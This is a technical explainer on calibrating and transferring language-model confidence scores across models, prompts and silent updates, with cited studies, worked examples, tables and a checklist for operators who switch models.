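| A recalibration map | Answers at every level of confidence are right as often as before |

Reusing a recalibration map on another model requires more than reusing a threshold, because confidence has to correspond to the same accuracy in both models along the whole scale, not just above one point. Even models from the same family may not meet this condition.

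*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of eliciting confidence from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when the model stated it together with the answer (AUROC 0.956) than when a separate request asked for it afterwards (0.920). Sonnet's did so better with the separate request (0.959) than when stated with the answer (0.937). DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the reversal may be due to chance.

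The difference in average confidence between the two methods is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek gave an average confidence of 77.6% when asked in a separate request, although it answered 90.9% of the questions correctly. A threshold chosen for one method would therefore be wrong for the other, even on the same model. Rewording the separate request moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. One rewording raised DeepSeek's AUROC and lowered Sonnet's, so a prompt tuned on one model may not be the best for another.

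### The same threshold on two models

In an invented example, an operator accepts answers given with a stated confidence of 90% or more and sends the rest to a reviewer. The operator chose that threshold for Model A and then switches to Model B, which is equally accurate overall.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Answers stated at 90% or more | 600 | 950 |
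| Wrong answers among these | 30 | 180 |
| Accuracy above the threshold | 95% | 81% |
| Share of all wrong answers accepted | 15% | 90% |

After the switch, users receive 180 wrong answers instead of 30. The reviewer receives 50 answers instead of 400, which could easily look like an improvement.

A recalibration map refitted for B, with a single value for this group, would replace every stated confidence of 90% or more with 81%, and a system that requires 90% would then accept none of these answers. The operator can do better only if B's stated confidence within the group distinguishes more accurate answers from less accurate ones. Suppose B stated 99% or more for 500 of the 950 answers, and 25 of those 500 were wrong. A threshold of 99% would bring the error rate back to 5% and send the other 500 of the 1,000 answers to the reviewer. If B had stated 95% for all 950, no threshold could separate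 them, and the operator would have to accept an error rate of 19% or have someone review everything.

The 81% is itself an estimate. If $p$ is the accuracy above the threshold and $n$ is the number of labelled answers there, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 labels, the margin of error is 11 percentage points either way, so the accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 92%. That is usually enough to show that Model A's 95% no longer applies, but not enough to choose a new threshold precisely. With 400 labels, the margin is 4 points.

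Real models can differ by about as much. In Sánchez's document test, 17% of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave with a stated confidence of 90% or more were wrong, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5.

### Thresholds in six small classifiers

In October 2026, Talukder and Haque measured how much the right threshold varies between models (*When to Assist and What to Suggest*). They studied an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers a hint, such as a name the user is trying to remember. A small model called a gate scores each pause from 0 to 1, and the assistant offers a hint if the score reaches a threshold. The test had 28,058 pauses. About 12% needed a hint, and a hint at any other pause was a false alarm.

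| Gate model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Threshold for 5% false alarms | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.710 | 0.545 | 0.081 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.725 | 0.565 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.043 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.205 | 0.115 | 0.076 |

The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied across models from 0.205 to 0.725. Talukder and Haque also ran the gates at each other's settings and measured F1, which combines the share of allowed hints that were needed with the share of needed hints that the gate allowed. In the worst case, Gemma 3 270M lost 28.0 F1 points.

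With a limit of 5% false alarms, the first four models in the table need almost the same threshold, but both Gemma models need very different ones. An operator who tested only the first four could wrongly conclude that thresholds carry over to other models. A threshold can also carry over between two models when a recalibration map would not. RoBERTa and Llama have nearly identical thresholds at 5%, but RoBERTa's ECE is more than three times as high.

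These scores are a classifier's probabilities that a pause needs a hint, which differ from a model's stated confidence that its answer is right. The threefold range doesn't apply to stated confidence, which many models keep between 80% and 100%. The study is still relevant because all six gates were trained to make the same decision on the same conversations and ended up with different scales. General-purpose models from different companies have less in common, and their stated confidence also depends on how they respond to the prompt.

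Talukder and Haque asked one general-purpose model for a yes-or-no decision and a confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58, so no threshold would have made it a good gate.

### When only the prompt changes

A threshold can also fail on the model it was fitted on. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (July 2026) showed this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using Qwen3-4B and school science questions. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option and wanted at most 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. To allow for chance, they chose the loosest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the error rate was at most 10%. They then changed the prompt template.

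| Prompt | Error rate, old threshold | Share answered, old threshold | Error rate, refitted | Share answered, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.073 | 86.9% | 0.073 | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | 0.078 | 90.0% | 0.078 | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.203 | 67.4% | 0.067 | 36.0% |

The formal wording barely changed the error rate, but the reasoning prompt raised it to 0.203, twice the allowed rate. Refitting lowered it to 0.067, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions.

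The share of questions answered fell from 87% to 67%, which looks like greater caution, but the number of wrong answers accepted per 100 questions rose from about 6 to about 14. Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning prompt, which spread the model's probability more widely. That would explain why the model answered fewer questions, but not why more of the accepted answers were wrong. Either the answers got worse or the confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were correct.

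This result comes from one small model, using token-probability confidence. Stated confidence also changes with the prompt, so a threshold or correction fitted to either measure should be refitted for each new prompt.

### Carrying over a recalibration map

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides the clearest test of corrections on related models. Khan and Misri fitted temperatures to 33 versions of Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and gives a probability for each option. Most of the versions were retrained copies. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence by evening out the probabilities, and one below 1 raises it.

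For questions with three to five options, the released English model needed a temperature of 0.75, but the retrained copies needed between 1.03 and 2.08. Applying the released model's correction to the copies would have raised their confidence when it needed to be lowered. For questions with twelve options, the released model needed 4.20, but 30 of the 33 versions needed between 0.8 and 1.25, which is close to no correction. Khan and Misri advise refitting every version. Their data are synthetic and a language model labelled them, so the exact values apply only to this case.

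A correction fitted in one case can still help in another if both are wrong in the same direction. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applied corrections fitted on one dataset to two others and found improvements in every combination. Occasionally, the transferred correction did better than one fitted on the target dataset. The paper's explanation is that a dataset with a strong, consistent bias produces a more decisive correction, which helps on other datasets if they are biased in the same direction.

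Transfer can also work in only one direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found this both between datasets and between models in mathematical question answering. To see how it can happen, suppose the two models from the threshold example both average 95% confidence on their accepted answers. Model A's map leaves 95% unchanged, because 95% of its accepted answers are right, so applying it to Model B has no effect. Model B's map lowers 95% to 81%, which would make Model A underconfident by 14 points. The same map would help a third model that also averages 95% confidence but is right on 85% of its accepted answers, reducing its error from 10 points to 4.

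Systems that use several models together need to calibrate each one separately. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that confidence becomes comparable across models once each has been calibrated, so a system can use it to decide which model's answer to trust. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) also calibrated each model separately in a cascade, where a question goes to a larger model if the smaller model's confidence is low.

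In a cascade, the large model receives mostly hard questions, so its error rate is higher than in a test on all questions. Replacing the small model changes which questions reach the large one, so the operator should check the large model's threshold too, even though that model has not changed.

### Changes the provider doesn't announce

An operator may not know that the model has changed. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address customers send requests to. In the best-known example, the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change in the version name.

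*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports evidence that undisclosed changes to model services are pervasive, for open models as well as closed ones. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They requested the probabilities for a single token, compared each set of 24 readings with the next, and reported a change only when the difference was far outside the service's normal variation. They inferred most of the changes from the readings alone, because they had no independent record of what the provider had done.

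*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a black-box test for services that don't reveal probabilities. Both kinds of test can show that something has changed, but not whether an old threshold still works. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a published evaluation may not be the one customers are using. A published calibration figure can therefore go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

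A model's answers can change even when its accuracy barely does. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B further on medical questions and tested it on four other subjects before and after. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. An operator who paired the old model's right-or-wrong marks with the new model's confidence would have the wrong mark for about 7% of the questions.

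*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple check that needs no labels. The operator keeps a fixed set of requests and measures how often the system's decision changes between versions:

$$D = P\bigl(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the decision for request $x$, such as answering or escalating. In the threshold example, the number of accepted answers rises from 600 to 950, so $D$ is at least 0.35, which would reveal the problem before anyone marked an answer. The check can't detect an answer that changes from right to wrong while the system still accepts it, so it doesn't replace marking.

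### What refitting costs

The calculation is fast. Khan and Misri's code took about 21 milliseconds for 1,065 items, and nearly all the work was in labelling them. The number of labels an operator needs depends on the goal.

Improving calibration on average takes few labelled examples. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found substantial improvements with 50. For Laya, a temperature needed about 10 labels in each group of questions, Platt scaling about 20, histogram binning about 40 and isotonic regression about 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at about 40 labels per group.

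To be 95% confident that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong, an operator needs at least 29 labelled answers above the threshold, even if all of them are right, because $0.9^{28}$ is slightly above 0.05 and $0.9^{29}$ is below it. If any of them are wrong, the operator needs more. Salem and colleagues measured the effect of moving Llama 3.1 8B from a set of exam questions to the science questions.

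| Labelled science questions | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

With few labels, the procedure limits the operator's risk by withholding answers. The old threshold, fitted on the exam questions, would have let through answers to 28.8% of questions, about as many as a new threshold fitted on 50 labels. The error rate was supposed to exceed 10% in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 9% to 11% of them when the three models were tested, even with no change of prompt or questions.

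Incorrect labels can also spoil a fit. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. Grading errors also make a model look more overconfident than it is. After Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand and excluded one disputed question, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

A new fit should be tested on answers that weren't used to make it. Khan and Misri's correction improved 31 of the 33 versions of Laya when the test questions came from the same sets as the fitting questions, but only 21 when they came from a set not used for fitting. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, keep the original confidence unless separate labelled answers provide strong evidence that the correction lowers the Brier score. They also found that a lower Brier score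 doesn't always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

### What refitting cannot repair

Most recalibration maps don't change how answers rank by confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the Platt maps fitted to stated confidence were strictly increasing in all 22 combinations of model and task, so each threshold on the recalibrated confidence accepted the same answers as some threshold on the original confidence. For a system that only accepts or rejects answers, refitting the map therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold.

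Neither a threshold nor a correction helps if a model's confidence doesn't vary, as in small models that give almost every answer the same high number. Cacioli notes that in such cases a measure based on the model's token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. But token probabilities can have the same problem. Zellinger and Thomson found that GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, gave its answer a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of one set of exam questions.

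A map also can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence score. Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that states 80% for every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake. Recalibration can remove only the calibration error from the Brier score. Dey and colleagues divide the rest into unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome and information about correctness that the confidence score lacks. If the model had stated 90% for every answer, recalibration would lower its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is due entirely to this missing information, which only another input could supply, such as whether the question involves a unit of time.

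A single correction can make calibration worse when a model is overconfident on some groups of questions and underconfident on others. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on twelve-option questions and slightly underconfident on those with three to five options, although its expected calibration error (ECE) over all questions looked acceptable at 0.073. Using one temperature for all questions raised the ECE to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039.

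The difference was even larger for decisions about which questions to answer. With a target of 10% errors and one threshold on the original confidence, 6.9% of the questions were answered, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. With one threshold after the separate corrections, 46.3% were answered, and 10.5% of those answers were wrong. Separate thresholds on the uncorrected confidence did almost as well, with 45.4% answered and 10.3% of those answers wrong, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately.

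Subgroups also matter when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues fitted a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, with difficulty defined by another model's confidence, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 31% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, this fell to 2% for both models. Much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions, since in a related test a single stricter threshold was about as safe for each group when equally few questions were answered. An operator who can't identify the groups in advance can therefore still reduce the risk by sending more answers to review.

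### A procedure for changing models

The following checks are ordered from least to most work, and if one fails, the figures from later checks are hard to interpret. They use a saved set of questions that resembles the system's real work, with the exact prompt, settings and model version it will use. An outside predictor trained on several models' answers would need the same checks.

1. **Parse rate.** Count the replies with a usable confidence value, separately for each main type of question. If many are missing, change the prompt or the output format and start again, because the change can also alter the confidence values.
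2. **Spread.** Count how often the model states each value and how many answers pass the old threshold. This needs no labels, and in the threshold example it would show the jump from 60% to 95%. If nearly every answer has the same value, try another scale or use token-probability confidence.
3. **Discrimination.** Mark the answers and calculate AUROC, both overall and within the main groups of questions. What matters here is the number of errors: 50 answers from a model that is right 81% of the time contain only about ten. If AUROC is close to 0.5, no threshold will help, and the system needs a different signal.
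4. **Calibration.** Measure accuracy above the old threshold, with its margin of error. If it is too low, fit a new threshold or map on some of the labelled answers and test it on the rest, again checking the main groups separately. Until the new fit passes, send more answers to review.

If the provider can change the model without notice, the operator can repeat the first two checks every week at little cost and grade a new sample whenever the results change.

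## Can one outside predictor judge the answers of many models?

One outside predictor can rank the answers of many models by how likely they are to be right, even for models it was not trained on. Its probabilities transfer less well than its rankings and often need refitting for a new model or a new kind of question. How much the predictor improves on a model's own confidence depends on the model and the questions.

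### How an outside predictor works

To build an outside predictor, developers collect answers from one or more models, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a separate model to predict the mark. Given a new question and answer, the predictor estimates the probability that the answer is right. It doesn't use the answering model's stated confidence, so the way that model uses a confidence scale can't distort the result.

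The predictor might base its judgement on the kinds of question models tend to get wrong, on knowledge of the subject, or on signs of error in the answer's wording. None of these requires privileged access to the model that answered.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained open models on answers marked right or wrong. Mistral 7B learned to tell Llama 2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama 2 7B itself did. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat simpler methods. When the researchers replaced the real answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the questions could help predict the marks, the predictor still did fairly well but clearly worse than before, so it had been using both the question and the answer. These models are now obsolete, but newer studies have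 found the same kind of transfer.

### Does a model judge its own answers better than another model does?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested self-prediction directly in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in September 2025). They collected free-form answers to MMLU exam questions, and a judge model marked them against the answer key. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 marked answers from one model and tested it on about 3,500 others. The predictor's confidence was its P(True) for the answer. In a second version, the predictor was given only the question and predicted whether the model would get it right. The table gives the AUROC for two large models.

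| Predictor | What it saw | Answers by Qwen2.5 72B | Answers by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | Question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama got 78.3%. A predictor that knows the right answer can check Llama's answer against it. Hiding Llama's answers removed most of that advantage, and the two models then predicted Llama's results about equally well.

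Averaging the two self-predictions and the two cross-predictions from the same figures gives a fairer comparison. Each model appears once as predictor and once as target in both averages, so differences in ability cancel. With the answer visible, self-prediction averaged 0.813 and cross-prediction 0.830. With only the question visible, self-prediction averaged 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743. Self-prediction was also higher in two pairs of smaller models when only the question was visible, by 0.009 and 0.005. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a slight advantage for self-prediction is also possible.

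Training might have hidden the models' existing ability to assess themselves, so the researchers also had five models without that training judge their own and one another's answers. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84. It was also the only model that judged its own answers at least as well as every other model did.

### One predictor for eight models

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3 8B predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the pooled answers of eight models. These models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The table compares the generalized model with specific predictors, each trained only on the answers of the model it judges. The pool did not include answers from Qwen3 32B or from Phi-3-mini, which belongs to a fifth family.

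| Model judged | In the pool? | AUROC, general | AUROC, specific | ECE, general | ECE, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0.865 | 0.811 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 0.867 | 0.835 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Phi-3-mini | No | 0.876 | 0.853 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.022 |

The general predictor matched or beat the specific ones at ranking, even for the two models whose answers were not in its training data. Part of its advantage may come from more data, since it was trained on answers from eight models and each specific predictor on answers from only one.

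It also ranked answers better than the models' own P(True), though the margin varied widely. For Llama 3 70B, its AUROC was 0.849, against 0.584 for P(True). For Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, the figures were 0.877 and 0.861, so an operator who wanted only a ranking would have gained little from using it.

Changing the questions hurt the predictor more than changing the model did. When the researchers tested the MMLU predictor on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Refitting it on 5% of TriviaQA, about 700 marked answers, lowered the ECE to 0.031.

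Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill learned from past results and doesn't rely on introspection. But the predictor hardly depended on the identity of the model that produced those results. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the answering model's name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor therefore seems to have learned mostly which questions are hard and which answers look wrong, whichever model gave them.

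### Is self-knowledge absent or only hidden?

A model could have some self-knowledge without showing any advantage in these tests. If two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, a predictor built on one will do well on the other, and any private information a model has will improve its self-predictions only slightly on average.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect with probes that predicted a model's correctness from activations at the end of the question. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used those of another model reading the same question. Pairs of models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Across all questions, probes using a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. On questions where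 only one of the two models was right, these probes did better in factual recall, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the three factual datasets, but had no advantage in mathematics.

This is evidence of model-specific information, but that information has very little practical use. The published differences imply that, on the TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed, even a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6. Selecting these questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because whenever that model knows the answer, the model being judged must be wrong, so signs of knowledge mislead the probe. But they can mislead it only if activations contain information about what one particular model knows.

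Models' own statements show even less sign of self-knowledge specific to each model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from several companies to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question. When two models disagreed, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to do better, and the small difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were harder, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked about their confidence. The study used yes-or-no judgements, mostly made before the model answered, so a percentage given for a finished answer might contain more information specific to the model.

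Comparing two versions of the same model is a stricter test. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that a model got right at one stage of training and wrong at another. Because the question is the same both times, its difficulty can't help predict which answer is right. For Marin 8B on quiz questions, the probability that the model gave to its answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions and 0.760 on those where the two versions differed. A predictor trained on the tested versions scored 0.890 and 0.825. The 0.760 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that simply trusted later versions more scored 0.783 for the same model on a different quiz set.

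An outside model that has read a model's record can also predict its general behaviour better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read records of other models' measured behaviour and predicted what they would do on new questions. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual behaviour, compared with 0.19 when the models predicted themselves from their own records.

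In these settings, therefore, a model's self-knowledge adds little to predictions of whether its answers are correct, particularly when the predictor can read the answers. The results don't show that models lack self-knowledge, and the best evidence for it comes from factual recall.

### Pinocchio and thirteen unseen models

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (September 2026) applied the method to newer commercial models in *Pinocchio*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter predictor on 32,419 marked answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3.5 397B. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of them with images. They preferred benchmarks on which strong models get 20% to 80% of the questions right, because a predictor can't learn to recognise errors if the models make hardly any.

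Pinocchio reads the question, the first 800 characters of the answer, the name of the benchmark and, if it was trained on the model, the model's name. It then compares its scores for two tokens, $z_{\text{right}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{right}}}}{e^{z_{\text{right}}} + e^{z_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

The predictor's AUROC was 0.862 on new questions answered by the seven models used in its training. On thirteen models not used in its training, the AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the predictor was trained.

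How well the predictor judged older and weaker models depended on which models' answers it was trained on. A version trained only on answers from the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding GPT-5 Mini's answers raised this to 0.778, and adding those of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. The final version scored at least 0.825 on each of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, above its average. Older models are therefore not harder to judge as long as the training data include weaker models' errors. Adding models also added data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

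The headline figures may be too high for ordinary use, because a real user's question doesn't come with the name of a benchmark. On the main test set, removing the model's name lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.850, and removing the benchmark's name as well lowered it to 0.813. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. AUROC was 0.958 on LiveBench, a mixed test of reasoning, mathematics and coding, but 0.653 on graduate-level science and 0.557 on a set of expert questions with images.

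Pinocchio's predictions reflect more than the difficulty of the question. Hayes and colleagues tested it on 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. It ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726, whereas a predictor based only on question difficulty would score 0.5. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" barely changed its performance. A version with only 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the full one, which suggests that the predictions depend more on features of the text than on knowledge of the answers.

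### Did calibration transfer too?

Pinocchio's probabilities did not transfer as well as its ranking, and AUROC measures only the ranking. Hayes and colleagues checked calibration on four of the unseen models, before and after fitting a recalibration map to 100 marked answers from each.

| Unseen model | AUROC | ECE, no refitting | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
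| Mistral 7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

An ECE of 0.21 to 0.30 is too large for any fixed threshold to be safe. Even on the four strongest training models, the ECE was 0.131. One hundred marked answers corrected most of the calibration error, and about the same number worked when the researchers left a whole subject area out of training.

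Without refitting, the generalized correctness model did much better, with an ECE of 0.017 and 0.029 on its two unseen models. The abilities of the training models may explain the difference. The generalized correctness model was trained on models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the two unseen models probably fell within their range of ability. Most of Pinocchio's training models were far stronger than the four in the table, and a predictor that has learned how often strong models succeed on a benchmark will probably overrate a weak one. Neither study tested this explanation.

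Good average results can also hide failures on individual models. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied a fixed predictor to software agents it had not seen and found little difference between agents overall. But the predictor was miscalibrated in every check on that benchmark when it predicted success for GPT-5 Mini or failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

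Reusing a predictor is safer when the new model is a later training stage of the old one. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a predictor trained at one stage of a model's reinforcement learning kept an AUROC of at least 0.869 and an ECE of at most 0.119 at other stages. It was less reliable on some versions of the model trained with a different method.

### Probes that carry over between models

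An operator with access to a model's activations could use a probe instead of a text predictor. Ordinary probes don't transfer between models, because two models can have different numbers of activations, and even when the numbers match, the activations don't mean the same thing. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, October 2026) avoids this problem by describing each question by its similarity to a fixed set of other questions, called anchors.

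Let $g(x)$ be the activations from all layers for question $x$, joined into one long list, and let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the anchors. The new description of the question is

$$R(x) = \bigl[s(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, s(g(x), g(a_k))\bigr], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Each entry is the angle between a question and an anchor. Suppose a question lies 40° from an algebra anchor and 75° from a geometry anchor in one model. If the angles are similar in a second model, a probe trained on the first can work on the second unchanged. With 300 anchors, each question's description has 300 numbers, whatever the model's size. A new model only has to process the anchors once and needs no marked answers.

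The most relevant test used the first 128 tokens to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. Probes trained on the model being tested had an average AUROC of 0.818. Probes transferred from another model reached 0.780, about the same as ordinary probes trained on the model being tested (0.779). But on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the original group, the transferred probes scored 0.524, close to chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probes failed to detect it.

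A second failure occurred on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probes there predicted which of two options was right, not whether the model would choose it, so the result is weaker evidence about self-assessment. Average AUROC fell from 0.891 for a model's own probe to 0.731 for one transferred from another model. Most of the drop came from Llama 3.2 3B, where every transferred probe was near chance although the model's own probe worked well. That model was the least accurate on the test, and probes generally transferred worse to less accurate models. Low accuracy is unlikely to explain the GPT-OSS-20B failure, because transferred probes worked very well on that model's trivia answers. An operator would have needed answers marked right or wrong to notice either problem.

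### Outside predictor or the model's own confidence?

The most direct comparison comes from Hayes and colleagues, who scored 1,953 answers from GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 in several ways.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, refitted | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

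Refitted stated confidence had almost no calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. About half the answers were right, so giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence would have scored about 0.249. Refitted stated confidence improved on that score by only 0.018, while Pinocchio improved on it by 0.085 despite its higher calibration error.

The size of this gap depends on the test. GPT-5.2's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 here, but 0.88 in Dai and Wang's study, which used different questions and a different prompt. Hayes and colleagues chose difficult benchmarks and did not collect stated confidence from the newer models, so the comparison doesn't show how Pinocchio would do against the best current self-assessments.

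| | Refitted stated confidence | Outside text predictor | Borrowed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's replies | The model's replies | The model's activations |
| Extra cost per answer | A few more tokens, or a second request | One pass through a small model, about 0.1 seconds | A comparison with stored anchors |
| Marked answers to build it | None | About 1,000 to 80,000 | About 500 to 2,000 |
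| Marked answers for a new model | About 50 to 100 | About 100 | None to run it, some to check it |
| Main risk | The numbers barely vary, or follow the prompt | The probabilities are wrong for a new model or subject | The ranking fails without warning |

An outside predictor doesn't save much labelling when the model changes, because both it and stated confidence need about 100 marked answers for a reasonable fit. It does rank answers better where stated confidence is nearly constant. Building the original training set takes the most work, but an operator can avoid this by using a released predictor, if the questions it was trained on are similar enough to the operator's own.

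The same marked answers can test both methods. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in the Pinocchio study, but not one as small as the 0.016 between the generalized correctness model and Qwen3 32B's own P(True).
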